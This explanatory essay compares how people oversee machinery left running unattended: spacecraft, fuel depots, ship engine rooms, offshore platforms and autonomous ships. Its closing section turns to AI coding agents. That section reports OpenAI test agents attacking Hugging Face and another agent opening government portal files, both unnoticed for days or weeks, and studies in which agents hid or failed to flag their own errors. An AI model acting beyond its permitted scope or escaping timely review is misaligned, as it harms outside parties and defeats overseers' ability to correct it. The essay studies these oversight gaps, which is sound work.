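- Standard procedure required a review board before anyone declared a key component dead, and nobody convened one.
- NASA's simulator had indicated problems with the plan, and an engineer was still trying to explain them when the second alarm came.
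- After two earlier safe modes caused by ground software, someone had recommended a full review of the procedures, which the team postponed for other work.

Past success had made the team confident. In March 1998 it had hurried a recovery in the same way and triggered a second safe mode, but still got the spacecraft back unharmed. NASA's *Million Mile Rescue* (2013) points out that the revised commands had not been in use during any of the four earlier safe modes, so those recoveries had not tested them. NASA had tested each change separately in a simulator, but never all of them together.

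Staffing had declined over the course of the mission. Only two people on the European side knew the spacecraft well, and neither could read the language used for the command procedures. The post of NASA operations director had gone from full-time to less than a tenth of one person's job. It had also changed hands five times, most recently three weeks before the accident.

Engineers eventually recovered SOHO. By December all its instruments were working again, according to NASA's *SOHO Re-Certification Board Conclusions and Recommendations* (1998), but it had lost its backup for sensing roll. The board recommended more staff and stronger management. A relaxed, well-staffed team could also have left out the missing command, but the schedule took away the time to find the mistake.

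### The fuel depot at Buncefield

Buncefield, north of London, was the fifth largest fuel depot in Britain. Its Tank 912 had a gauge that showed supervisors the fuel level and set off alarms, and a separate switch meant to stop the filling if the gauge failed. *Buncefield*, by the two regulators that investigated as the Competent Authority, describes how both failed on the same night.

A tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England began to fill with gasoline at 6:50 p.m. on December 10, 2005. At 3:05 the next morning its gauge stuck, so the screen showed a steady level while the fuel kept rising. A separate high-level switch that should have stopped the flow did not work. Fuel began spilling from the roof at 5:37, and a cloud of vapor spread until it was about 360 meters across. At 6:01 somebody pressed the fire alarm, which started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited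 the vapor. The explosion injured more than 40 people, none fatally, and the fire burned for five days.

The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they did not always record the fault. The operations manager did not know how often it stuck, and the contractor that maintained it never found out why.

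The switch had a test lever that needed a padlock to keep it in the working position. The contractor's staff thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off, so the proof test meant to reveal hidden failures introduced one. The lever either stayed in the inoperable position after the test or could fall into it.

Meanwhile the depot was handling four times as much fuel as in its early years, and much of the increase came when a neighboring Shell terminal closed in 2002. Supervisors worked 12-hour shifts, up to 84 hours in a week, with no fixed breaks. Tank space was so short that they sometimes let fuel rise past the gauge's highest alarm. They could not directly read the flow from two of the three pipelines, and shortly before the explosion the flow in one of those two rose from 550 to 900 cubic meters an hour without their knowledge. For a tank with room for another 900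 cubic meters, that change cuts the time to overflow from 98 minutes to 60.

Some staff could see that the system was in trouble. One supervisor asked for a backup switch, and others brought in an alarm clock to remind them when tanks were nearly full. The operations manager offered to resign because of the pressure. Yet supervisors resisted hiring another colleague because they would lose overtime pay.

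Another check was available that night. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, reports that operators could tell the gauge system what a tank was supposed to be doing, and the system would raise an alarm if the level did something else. Nobody had set this up properly for Tank 912. The alarm might well have caught the fault, since the level in a tank that is supposed to be filling should not stay steady for two and a half hours.

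Courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, and regulators and the industry agreed on stricter standards for fuel storage, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. The judge blamed slackness, inefficiency and complacency more than cost cutting. That seems a fair explanation for the missing padlock, since it would have been missing at a quiet depot too. Workload better explains why nobody followed up the 14 faults.

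### What the cases prove

These four cases drew investigations because they ended badly. Many other crews must have skipped similar checks without an accident, and nobody wrote a report about them. The cases show how operational tempo can lead crews to skip checks, but not how often it does.

The same checks had lapsed before without disaster. Another busy tank at Buncefield had no working switch for at least nine months and did not overflow. A hypothetical example shows how such a lapse can last so long. Suppose a gauge sticks 50 times a year, always while the tank is filling, and supervisors notice 99% of the time. With a dead switch, the tank overflows about once in two years. With a switch that works 99 times out of 100, it overflows about once in 200 years. Even with the dead switch, the supervisors will probably see no overflow in the first year.

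To measure the effect of tempo, researchers need to compare accidents per hour of use. If a fleet flies twice as many hours and has twice as many accidents, the increase reflects only the extra hours flown. If a higher tempo itself makes accidents more likely, the number per hour should rise. The rate could also fall, because crews who work more get more practice.

GAO's figures for the Navy allow a similar comparison, though of broken equipment rather than accidents. Between 2009 and 2014, the average daily number of casualty reports, which record degraded or failed equipment, rose by 69% for ships based in the US and by 116% for ships based abroad. The ships abroad started with fewer reports and ended with more. This fits the mechanism, but the Navy did not choose at random which ships to base abroad, and the two groups may have differed in age and type. Many more ships also joined the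 group abroad in 2014, although that group had already overtaken the US-based ships in 2013.

The accidents are too few to settle whether ships based in Japan were at greater risk. Three of the Navy's four serious mishaps at sea in 2017 involved ships based there. Ships based abroad made up 14% of the fleet, so if mishaps were random, the chance that at least three of the four would involve that group is about 1%. But most ships at home are not out sailing. If the fair comparison is with the roughly 100 ships overseas at any time, about 40 of which are based abroad, the chance is about 18%, and the pattern could easily be luck. Counting only the 13 ships at Yokosuka, the port where all three were based, lowers the chance to about 1% again, but that means choosing the group after seeing which ships had accidents. Yokosuka is also at the mouth of Tokyo Bay, where any ship has more traffic to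 avoid.

A proper study would need far more mishaps. If high tempo raised the mishap rate per hour by half, researchers comparing equal hours at high and normal tempo would need about 200 mishaps in total for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. At four a year, that would take the Navy 50 years. Minor faults and near misses are more common, so researchers can get answers from them sooner, provided that busy crews still report them, which the busy crew at Buncefield did not.

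### Checks that nobody on site can waive

The people who decide whether to skip a check often gain time by skipping it, so one remedy is to take the decision away from them. In October 2017 the Navy cancelled all its Risk Assessment and Mitigation Plans. Any operation outside the surface force commander's guidance now requires notice to a four-star fleet commander, according to the U.S. Navy's *Navy Readiness Reform Oversight Committee One Year Later* (2019).

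This is weaker than a ban, since it requires only notice, not permission. But it makes skipping a requirement more awkward and leaves a record of who knew. The larger weakness is that the admiral may want the ship at sea even more than its captain does. The Navy's review put much of the blame on the operational commanders of the fleet around Japan, who had allowed the lax certification. It would be better to ask someone who is responsible for the condition of the ships and has no missions to fill. SOHO had nobody like this. Investigators found that after the agencies put its project scientist in charge, no manager on either side clearly spoke for the safety of the spacecraft.

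SOHO also shows that people can skip a written rule late at night. The team was supposed to convene a review board before giving up on Gyro B, but the control system accepted the command without one. Designers can build such checks into the system. The ground software could have blocked any command to switch off a safety gyroscope until someone outside the team entered an approval. Similarly, a tank's inlet valve could stay shut unless the tank's high-level switch has passed a recent test and its lever is back in the working position.

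A hard limit can be dangerous if it takes effect at the wrong moment. A Patriot that restarted automatically during an attack would be out of operation for up to 90 seconds. The designer could instead let the crew restart it at any quiet moment between the eighth and sixteenth hours of operation, which still leaves a margin before the system loses its targets at about 20 hours. The rule should also name in advance the emergencies that justify an exception, such as a spacecraft losing power, when there is no time for a committee review.

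Exceptions should also expire. In 2004, Tank 912 stayed in use for almost three months after staff learned that its earlier switch did not work. If permission to fill it had lasted only a week, someone would have had to renew it about a dozen times. The regulators similarly say that staff should record each time they work outside normal limits and that managers should review each case. These measures work only while exceptions are rare enough to avoid approval fatigue.

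Strict rules also fail if crews lack the time to follow them. A crew with 40 hours of mandatory checks and only 30 hours available will sign for some it hasn't done, and the records will be less accurate than if it had openly applied for a waiver. The owner has to add people or accept less output. For the Navy, less output would have meant fewer ships at sea. At Buncefield, a rule against filling any tank without a working switch would have closed one of the busiest tanks for nine months or, more likely, led someone to get the switch fixed.

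## Ship engine rooms and other machinery left unattended by design

The Buncefield depot kept using tanks whose backup switches did not work. Many merchant ships follow a stricter rule, leaving the engine room unattended at night only while the fire detectors, alarms and other safeguards are in order. When one fails, engineers go back to standing watches until they repair it.

Seafarers call this arrangement UMS, for unattended or unmanned machinery space. Many ships had run this way for decades when Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch described the practice in its *Report on the investigation of the engine room fire* (2001). Few other forms of intermittent oversight have been used for so long or have such detailed rules.

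### The rules since 1971

The basic design dates from the *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971) by IMCO, the United Nations shipping agency now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO). IMCO counted an engine room as unattended when the watchkeeper was somewhere he could not use sight, smell, touch and hearing to detect danger. The engine room therefore counted as unattended even with people in a control room next to the engines, unless they could see the machinery well and somebody inspected the machinery at reasonable intervals.

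IMCO wanted instruments to make up for those lost senses so that, "so far as is reasonable and practicable," removing the watchkeeper would not make the ship less safe. It assumed that qualified people would be on board to answer alarms. It also told governments to make sure ships carried enough crew to maintain the plant and to return to manned operation if essential controls or alarms failed.

The main rules are now in the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). They took effect on September 1, 1984, according to the U.S. Coast Guard. *Unattended machinery spaces*, guidance from the ship survey and certification company DNV, quotes the central requirement that safety in all sailing conditions, including maneuvering, be "equivalent to that of a ship having the machinery spaces manned." This is stricter than the 1971 wording, but it does not define how to measure equivalence.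 In practice, owners demonstrate equivalence by fitting the required equipment and showing that it works, and are not asked for accident rates.

### A day and a night

The Military Sealift Command runs supply ships for the US Navy with civilian crews. Its *Periodically Unattended Machinery Space Operation on MSC Ships* (2001) requires chief engineers on suitable ships to treat unattended running as normal. The engineers do maintenance and repairs during the day, and the engine room is usually unattended from 5 p.m. to 8 a.m.

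Engineers must prepare the plant before they leave. The International Chamber of Shipping's *Engine room checklists and permits* has a 12-point list that starts with a complete round of the engine room, which has its own 52-point list. The engineers shut and drain the gas lines used for welding, put spare generators on standby and give the bridge control of the main engine. They make sure that no alarm is active or switched off without the chief engineer's permission. Finally, they check that everyone is out, tell the bridge and lock the doors. Military Sealift Command also requires a test each time of the alarm circuits, lights and sounders in the control room and on the bridge.

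One duty engineer then answers alarms until midnight, and another takes over until morning. At 11 p.m. the first engineer walks through the machinery spaces to look for anything the sensors have missed. If faults that no sensor can detect are equally likely to begin at any time of night, and the engineer always spots them, the round cuts the average wait for discovery from 7.5 hours to 3.9. Moving the round to 12:30 a.m. would shorten the average wait by only another nine minutes and would require an engineer to stay up for it.

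### Safeguards for fast and slow faults

The arrangement works because people handle only the faults that can wait for them. The times in this table are rough illustrations:

| Fault | Time to harm | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Engine loses lubricating oil | Seconds to minutes | Automatic shutdown |
| Working generator stops | Seconds | Standby generator starts itself |
| Fuel sprays onto hot metal | Minutes | Fire alarm; bridge starts the fire pumps |
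| Cooling water slowly overheats | Tens of minutes | Duty engineer answers an alarm |
| Small leak that no sensor covers | Hours | 11 p.m. round |
| Bearing wears | Weeks | Daytime maintenance |

#### Shutdown and standby

Stopping is not always safe for a ship. IMCO wanted serious malfunctions to shut down the affected machinery automatically, but also wanted the bridge to be able to override a main engine shutdown in an emergency. A ship about to drift onto rocks may need ten more minutes of power, even if that ruins the engine. For the same reason, if the remote control system fails, the propeller should keep its set speed and direction until an engineer takes over at the engine.

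Automatic recovery can also use up resources a person will need later. Large marine engines start on compressed air, and a controller that kept retrying a failed start could empty the air tanks before the engineer arrived. IMCO therefore limited the number of automatic attempts, except on systems where an alarm sounds while there is still enough air to start the engine.

Automatic bilge pumps, which remove water that collects at the bottom of a ship, can hide a fault. Suppose a pump starts whenever a one-cubic-meter well is full. If it normally runs once a day and now runs every hour, the ship is taking in 24 times as much water, but the water never rises high enough to set off an alarm. IMCO required ships to have an indication when an automatic pump runs more often than expected or cannot keep up.

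#### Fire

Engine-room fires usually start when a mist of flammable oil reaches an unprotected hot surface, according to *A structured, systemic methodology to improve maritime fire safety in machinery spaces* (James McNay, 2020). A person might smell the leak before it ignites, but a smoke detector reacts only after ignition. IMCO tried to prevent such leaks with fewer joints in oil pipes, screens around high-pressure fuel pipes and a tank that collects leaking fuel and sounds an alarm.

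Fire detectors must work in every part of the space, however it is ventilated, and installers must test them with real or simulated smoke or flames. The system must monitor itself for faults and switch to emergency power if the main supply fails. Its alarm must be different from all the others, and people on the bridge and a responsible engineer must be able to hear it.

#### Alarms that keep looking for a person

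An alarm sounds in the engine control room, on the bridge and in the engineers' quarters. A loss of power in the alarm system also triggers an alarm, and accepting one alarm must not stop the next from sounding. FirstEnergy's control room had no warning for a failure of its alarm system, so when the system failed one afternoon in 2003, its operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong.

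IMCO also wanted the officer on the bridge to see that somebody had accepted the alarm and was dealing with the fault. On the Military Sealift Command's ships, an alarm that nobody accepts sets off a second one to summon help. The ship's master decides in advance how long the officer on the bridge should wait before calling the duty engineer, and how much longer before calling the chief engineer. If each wait is five minutes, the chief may not hear of a fault for ten minutes, even if everyone follows the rules. With shorter waits, the officer would wake the chief for alarms that the duty engineer is already on the way to answer.

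The engineer who answers an alarm may have been asleep a few minutes earlier and may still be groggy. This is a good reason to automate the fastest responses and to let the engineer wake a colleague freely.

#### Protecting the engineer who goes in

A duty engineer who investigates an alarm alone could fall or breathe fumes without anyone knowing. The engineer tells the bridge before entering the engine room and again on leaving. Inside, the engineer must reset a dead-man alarm at short intervals, or it alerts others. According to the Marine Accident Investigation Branch, the industry introduced these alarms when engine rooms began to run unattended. They were meant for inspections of perhaps 20 minutes, and crews commonly set them to ten-minute intervals.

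#### Testing the alarms

A broken alarm goes unnoticed until somebody tests it. Military Sealift Command requires a weekly test of the alarms that summon help when nobody responds. The Netherlands Shipping Inspectorate wants ships to carry evidence that the crew has tested all the safeguards every four months.

Suppose a ship has 100 safety alarms and each one fails unnoticed once in 20 years on average. By the half-interval rule, the ship would have an average of 0.8 dead alarms if the crew tested them every four months, and 2.5 if the crew tested them yearly. Even a well-kept ship probably spends much of its time with at least one alarm out of order, so it is important that one dead sensor does not disable several safeguards. DNV lists standby starts that use a sensor independent of the alarm and shutdown functions.

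Outside inspectors cannot replace the crew's tests. DNV says its surveyors cannot test every sensor and alarm at the annual survey, so they use the crew's records to decide which ones to test. Some ships must have a DNV-approved test plan, but others, certified under different rules before two rulebooks merged, do not need one. If a crew has been signing for tests it did not do, the surveyor may discover this only if one of the alarms chosen for testing fails.

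#### Going back to manned watches

Military Sealift Command forbids unattended running if fire detection is not working in any main machinery space, the bridge cannot control the engines, the link to the engineers' call-out alarm is broken, or any machine essential to the ship's safety has failed. Engineers must also stay in the engine room while the ship takes on fuel, sails within three nautical miles of the US coast, maneuvers in tight spaces or transfers supplies to another ship at sea. The master or chief engineer can call them back in bad weather or heavy traffic.

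These rules settle in advance a question that people answer badly when they are tired and behind schedule. But following them uses a lot of labor. Keeping one engineer on watch from 5 p.m. to 8 a.m. takes 15 hours a night, or 105 hours a week, mostly from maintenance. The chief engineer loses that labor and also decides whether a safeguard counts as working, so there is some temptation to call a doubtful detector good enough. Engineers have to record disabled alarms in a separate logbook, and the ship has to report any fault its crew cannot repair, which makes it harder to ignore a problem quietly.

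### Whether it is as safe as a manned engine room

The law requires ships with unattended engine rooms to be as safe as ships with attended ones, but there appears to be no sound comparison of their accident rates. The case that they are equally safe rests on engineering judgment and decades of use. In that time, people would probably have noticed a very large increase in risk but could easily have missed a moderate one.

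Counting fires by day and by night would not be enough to show how leaving the engine room unattended affects fire risk. Crews attend the engine room during many of the riskier operations, such as fueling and maneuvering, and their daytime repairs can also start fires. Unattended hours fall mostly in open sea with every safeguard working, so a lower fire rate at night might come entirely from the easier conditions. The count could also make unattended hours look more dangerous than they are, since a fuel pipe fitted badly in the afternoon may not spray until midnight.

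A better study would look only at nights in open sea and compare unattended nights with nights when the same ships kept watches because of a fault unrelated to fire. As with the Navy's mishaps, researchers would need about 200 fires to have a good chance of detecting a 50% increase. If a ship has an engine-room fire once in 500 years of operation (an invented figure), 200 fires would take about 100,000 ship-years. The world's merchant fleet has tens of thousands of ships, so it would reach that total in a few years. Researchers would also need records of whether anyone was in the engine room at the time of each fire, and of how many hours ships spend with the engine room attended and unattended.

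#### The fire on the St Helena

The passenger ship RMS St Helena was equipped to run with its engine room unattended but kept one engineer on watch day and night. On August 25, 2000, the engineer on duty lifted a cover on a running engine to look for a coolant leak. Oil sprayed from a broken pipe and caught fire on the exhaust casing. He ran to the control room, stopped the engine and raised the alarm. Before he got back, two crew members who happened to be working nearby had put out the fire with a portable extinguisher, and nobody was hurt.

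This fire could be used to argue for either arrangement. It stayed small because people were there, but it started because a person opened the cover. It also happened at about 1:25 in the afternoon, when the same crew members would have been at work even on a ship that left its engine room unattended only at night.

The Marine Accident Investigation Branch concluded that keeping a lone engineer on watch did not make the ship obviously safer than running the engine room unattended, and exposed the engineer to the risks of being alone for long periods. This is the opinion of experienced investigators, not a measurement, but it suggests that a fair comparison depends on what kind of watch the ship would otherwise keep. The Netherlands Shipping Inspectorate considers continuous manning impossible under acceptable working conditions on smaller ships, so the realistic alternative to an unattended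 engine room on those ships may be one watched by an exhausted engineer.

McNay cites anecdotal evidence that operators "install and forget" fire safeguards and rely more on limiting fires than on preventing them. His audit of a working cruise ship found safety problems that had gone unnoticed. If such neglect is common, a ship can have all the required equipment and still fall short of equivalence.

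### Working alone at night

The St Helena's engineers worked alone in the engine room for four hours at a time, about 12 times as long as the inspections for which dead-man alarms were designed. They had to reset their alarm every 20 minutes, and it alerted others two minutes after a missed reset, so an engineer who collapsed just after a reset could have lain there for 22 minutes before anyone was alerted. The British authorities had agreed to the lone watches in 1992, although the ship's certificate required assistants on watch. After the fire, the owners voluntarily returned to two-person watches.

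*MLC Issues*, from the confidential reporting program CHIRP, includes a report from a crew member on a ship whose engine room officially ran unattended at night. Three junior engine-room workers worked four hours on and four hours off, and a senior engineer gave them jobs to do alone in the engine room at night. He became angry if they questioned an order and pushed them to work two more hours after a watch.

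CHIRP did not confirm the account. The company promised to investigate and then stopped answering, and the country where the ship was registered said it would follow up. If the report is true, the owner saved the cost of a proper watch but still had people working at night, without the colleagues a watch would have provided. CHIRP said that anyone alone in an engine room should use a patrol alarm or contact the bridge regularly, and that the hours broke international rules on rest.

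### Offshore platforms

Oil and gas companies leave some offshore platforms empty for months. Oseberg H, off Norway, began producing in 2018 without living quarters or a helicopter deck. Its owner, Equinor, designed it to need only one or two maintenance visits a year, and operators control it from another platform.

The main benefit is that fewer people are near the oil and gas. A hypothetical platform with 20 people always aboard would have about 175,000 person-hours of exposure a year. If ten people instead visited twice a year for two weeks each time, worked 12 hours a day and slept on a ship, the total would be 3,360 person-hours, or about 2% as much.

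The danger falls by less than 98%, because leaks tend to happen while visitors are aboard. Jan Erik Vinnem and colleagues studied Norwegian platforms and attributed more than half of the larger leaks to people working on the equipment. Suppose that half of all leaks happen this way and that both platforms leak equally often. The crewed platform has 20 people aboard for every leak, while the other has ten aboard for about half of them. The expected number of people present at a leak then falls by about three-quarters. A platform with fewer joints and valves should also leak less often, which would reduce the danger further.

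Traveling to a remote site for an inspection also carries risk. In December 2006, a helicopter on an eight-leg trip around gas platforms in Morecambe Bay, off northwest England, flew into the sea in the dark, killing all seven people aboard. Fewer, longer visits reduce this risk but leave longer gaps between inspections.

Those gaps matter most for small leaks. Gas detectors can close the wells automatically when they sense a large leak, but gas from a slow one may stay below their threshold or drift away from them in the wind. If a leak releases 100 grams an hour and workers make a daily round, they find it after 12 hours on average, when 1.2 kilograms have escaped. With a visit every six months, the averages are three months and about 220 kilograms. An owner may reasonably accept this when nobody is aboard to be hurt, but the next maintenance crew will be the first people exposed to the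 leak, so they need a gas reading from the platform before they board.

### Spacecraft between contacts

NASA's New Horizons probe spent 1,873 days of its flight to Pluto in hibernation, in stretches of 36 to 202 days. Its computer monitored the craft and sent a simple status tone to Earth once a week. This schedule used little antenna time on the ground, but controllers might not have learned of a problem for up to a week.

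On July 4, 2015, ten days before New Horizons was due to pass Pluto, its main computer became overloaded. The probe switched to its backup computer, entered safe mode and was out of contact for about 80 minutes. Controllers knew the cause within hours, but signals took nine hours to travel to the probe and back, and normal observations did not resume until July 7. Three days in safe mode around the closest approach would have meant missing the flyby observations, so controllers had programmed the probe to restart after a fault during that period and rejoin its schedule without waiting for help.

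Controllers routinely contacted the Kepler telescope every few days. It was healthy on April 4, 2016, but at the next contact on April 7 they found it in emergency mode, its lowest level of operation. NASA first estimated that it had been in that mode for about 36 hours. Emergency mode used a lot of fuel, so Kepler could not stay in it indefinitely. The team declared an emergency to get priority on NASA's antennas and had the telescope stable by April 10. The SOHO spacecraft was harder to save because its safe mode depended on a gyroscope that the ground team had switched off.

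Controllers can also cut off their own access to a craft, so it needs a way to undo their last action without their help. In July 2023, a mistaken command turned Voyager 2's antenna two degrees away from Earth, and contact stopped. The probe's program realigns the antenna several times a year without instructions, and the next realignment was due on October 15. If that worked, the loss of contact would last 86 days at most. Controllers restored contact on August 4 by sending a much stronger signal, but the realignment gave them a second chance if the signal failed.

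### The code for autonomous ships

Engineers on a ship with an unattended engine room can return to the machinery within minutes, but IMO now has rules for ships that may have no engineers aboard. IMO (2026) announced on May 21 that it had adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), which applies to cargo ships that can operate autonomously or under remote control. Few ships are fully crewless or remotely operated yet, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, although trials are increasing.

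The code took effect on July 1, 2026. It will be voluntary for at least two years, according to Marine Link's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026). Before the adoption, Marine Link gave January 1, 2032, as the earliest date for a mandatory version. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) includes a revised road map for the work.

The code requires every ship to have exactly one human master at a time. The master may work from a remote operations center on land, but must be aboard if anyone else is. Remote operators must be able to understand the information they receive from the ship's systems, check the systems' decisions and override them. They must also have "ample time and sufficient information" to take over.

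The code's equivalent of safe mode is a fallback state, which the ship enters when it can no longer stay within the limits set for its operation. Designers must define these states, assess their risks and make them testable. A ship may need more than one, because dropping anchor can hold it in shallow water but not in mid-ocean, where it may have to drift or keep moving slowly. A ship drifting at two knots toward a coast 12 nautical miles away would run aground in six hours, but elsewhere it might drift safely for days.

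If the connection to the center fails or deteriorates, the ship must respond, if necessary by entering a fallback state. A failure of the center itself must not endanger the ship. If nobody acknowledges a fire alarm, a second alarm must sound at the control stations and throughout the ship. These provisions follow the same pattern as the unattended engine room, except that the person is farther from the alarm.

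#### Several ships for one center

The code allows one center to look after several ships. Each ship needs its own document setting the minimum crew, and the center needs a plan for sharing watches and other tasks among the ships. Every government that issued one of those documents has to approve the plan. IMO notes that if a center approved for one ship wants to add a second, for example, the authorities may have to review the assumptions behind the first approval. Such a review is useful because an owner could otherwise keep adding ships until the operators fall behind.

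Operators' screens must group alerts by ship, and an operator must be able to pass one ship's alerts to a colleague. Any abnormal condition that affects more than one ship counts as an alarm, which is sensible given the danger of shared failures. The master and other dedicated operators should be able to take control of the ship for the duration of an emergency.

However, the code's chapters set no maximum number of ships per operator and no required response time. "Ample time" may mean seconds in a harbor and hours in mid-ocean, so a single figure would not suit every ship. But without figures, the limits depend on what each government approves. Suppose a center has six operators for 12 ships, and each emergency takes two operators. The center can handle three emergencies at once, with nobody left to watch the other nine ships. If a satellite failure or a bad software update affects all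 12, most of them will have to wait in their fallback states. The approving government should ask how long all the ships can wait at once.

Repair is a harder problem. The code requires qualified people, aboard or remote, to confirm the cause of faults and correct them. A remote operator can restart a pump or switch to a spare but cannot replace a leaking pipe, so a ship with no crew aboard, like an uncrewed naval vessel, needs enough spare capacity to reach a port or a repair crew.

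### What the arrangements have in common

| | Engine room at night | Empty platform | Spacecraft in cruise | Crewless ship under the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How people learn of trouble | Alarms in cabins and on the bridge | Alarms at a control center | Status signal or scheduled contact | Alerts at a remote center |
| What happens until they act | Shutdown or standby start | Wells close | Safe mode | Fallback state |
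| How soon they can repair by hand | Minutes | Hours or days, depending on weather | Almost never | When someone can board |
| When people stay closer | Fueling, tight maneuvers, broken safeguards | Repairs and well work | Launch, flybys and landings | Set for each phase of the voyage |

In each case, designers have given the machine a way to keep itself safe until people can respond. They have also made loss of contact detectable, so that no one mistakes silence for normal operation, and they keep people closer during stages that leave less time to respond. The machine has to be able to protect itself for as long as help takes to arrive. That may be only ten minutes for an engine room, several days of storm for a platform, or the time until the next contact for a spacecraft.

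The rule that machinery must not run unattended with a broken safeguard is hardest to apply when people are far away. If a fire detector fails on a crewed ship, the engineers can start standing watch that evening. A crewless ship in mid-ocean has nobody to do this, so it needs a second working detector or a plan for reaching port without one. Its owner has to arrange this before departure and decide which failures will end the voyage.

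## AI agents that work between human reviews

People leave software agents unattended by choice, so that the work continues while they sleep or do something else. They can stop an agent from any screen, whereas a crewless ship may be days away from the nearest engineer.

### How people supervise agents in late 2026

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) includes accounts from Anthropic's customers, among them an engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology. He started an agent at 10 p.m., and it ran until 5 a.m., leaving three proposed code changes for him to review in the morning. During the day, he runs three or four sessions in parallel and looks in on them when he needs to. He no longer approves commands one by one because an automated check screens each action. On October 22, Anthropic announced that the check would also become the default in most of its other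 apps.

Some agent runs last much longer than a night. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, cite a 25-hour run of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Claude Code projects that lasted several days. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a ten-day research campaign with about 40 experiments. Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, calls the most independent arrangement "management by exception", in which a program turns a backlog of tasks into continuous work and a person steps in only when something fails.

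Typical use is far more modest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives these figures for interactive Claude Code sessions in late 2025 and early 2026:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Median time the agent works before it stops | about 45 seconds |
| Time that one turn in 1,000 exceeds, autumn 2025 | just under 25 minutes |
| The same, January 2026 | over 45 minutes |
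| Sessions in which the user lets every action through | about 20% for newer users, over 40% after 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% for newer users, 9% for experienced ones |

These figures predate the automated check. According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

Anthropic sees the higher interruption rate among experienced users as a sign that they are still monitoring the agent. That is plausible, but most interruptions have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing information or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

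OpenAI reports that its researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI found that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

These figures count interventions, not minutes, so they don't show what share of their working time people spend on supervision. That share could be large even if each agent needs little help. Someone running four sessions that each need five minutes of attention an hour spends a third of their working time supervising them.

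Engineers on ships stay close to the machinery during the most difficult operations, but users of AI agents are, on average, less involved in more complex tasks. In Anthropic's data from customers who build their own agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Some users do supervise certain work more closely, as the ships' engineers do. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he checks every action by hand when a session touches live infrastructure. A manager at Garner Health does not let the check approve messages to other people.

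Unattended work also moves the burden to the final review. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that people cannot review more code just because their agents produce more. Anthropic says users with business accounts who use its automated check complete about 25% more code changes. If their total review time stays the same, each change gets about 20% less review time.

### How long two incidents went unnoticed

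On July 11–13, 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI began investigating activity in its own systems on July 19. On July 20, nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended, OpenAI realized that its agents were responsible.

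The delay may have been longer. It would be 11 days if the attack started on July 9, as Fortune (2026) reports. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had some of the information it needed well before then.

In the other incident, an OpenAI agent opened files on an Australian government portal on June 18, and OpenAI learned of it in August, between six and eleven weeks later.

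The agents acted much faster than people detected them. Fortune reports that they took 17,600 actions in the attack on Hugging Face, most of which failed. That averages one action every 15 seconds over three days. At that pace, they could have taken about 52,000 actions in the nine days before OpenAI identified them.

Reading the records also takes time. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that an investigation by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than 14 working weeks to read them all. Even a reviewer who had started on the first day might not have understood what the agents were doing before they caused harm.

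Two incidents are too few to estimate a typical delay. Both were eventually discovered, so they may make detection look faster than it is.

### Where long runs go wrong

When a person reviews finished work in the morning, the decisive error has often happened hours earlier. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The median error occurred 18% of the way through the run. In the runs where the researchers could measure the gap between the error and the visible failure, the median gap was 67% of the run.

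If the agent that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. had followed this pattern, it would have made its error at about 11:15 p.m., and the result would have appeared at about 4 a.m. But most runs in the study were short, typically 9 steps in one group and 33 in another, so the percentages may not hold for a seven-hour run.

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how an error can stay hidden. At step 2, an agent tried to enter a project folder. The command failed without an error message, and the agent carried on as if it had worked. By step 6 it had committed to building a website in the wrong folder. The first sign of trouble came at step 23, when another command reported that the folder was not part of the project.

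Management by exception has a serious problem when it relies on agents to ask for help, because they often fail to flag their own mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1,122 runs that contained a mistake. In 38.5% of them, the agent's reasoning never flagged the error, and in 69.5% the agent never recovered to solve the task.

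The same study suggests that checks on individual actions come late in the chain of errors. Faulty reasoning and planning accounted for 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions accounted for 24% of first mistakes and 45% of all mistakes, because many followed from an earlier bad plan. A check like Anthropic's can stop a dangerous command, but it is not designed to detect that an agent has been working on the wrong problem all night.

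#### When to look

Errors tend to occur early, so an early review should save more work than a late one. In Wang and colleagues' sample, more than half of the failed runs had gone wrong by the time they were a quarter complete. A user who starts a run at 8 p.m. and reads the plan and first results before bed could catch some of these errors before most of the work is done.

The reviewer would have to know what to look for, since the failure may not be visible yet. In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure appeared, and in 32 of those, the evidence was already there when the error first occurred. Agents acted on it in only seven runs, so a reviewer should compare the agent's assumptions with what it has seen.

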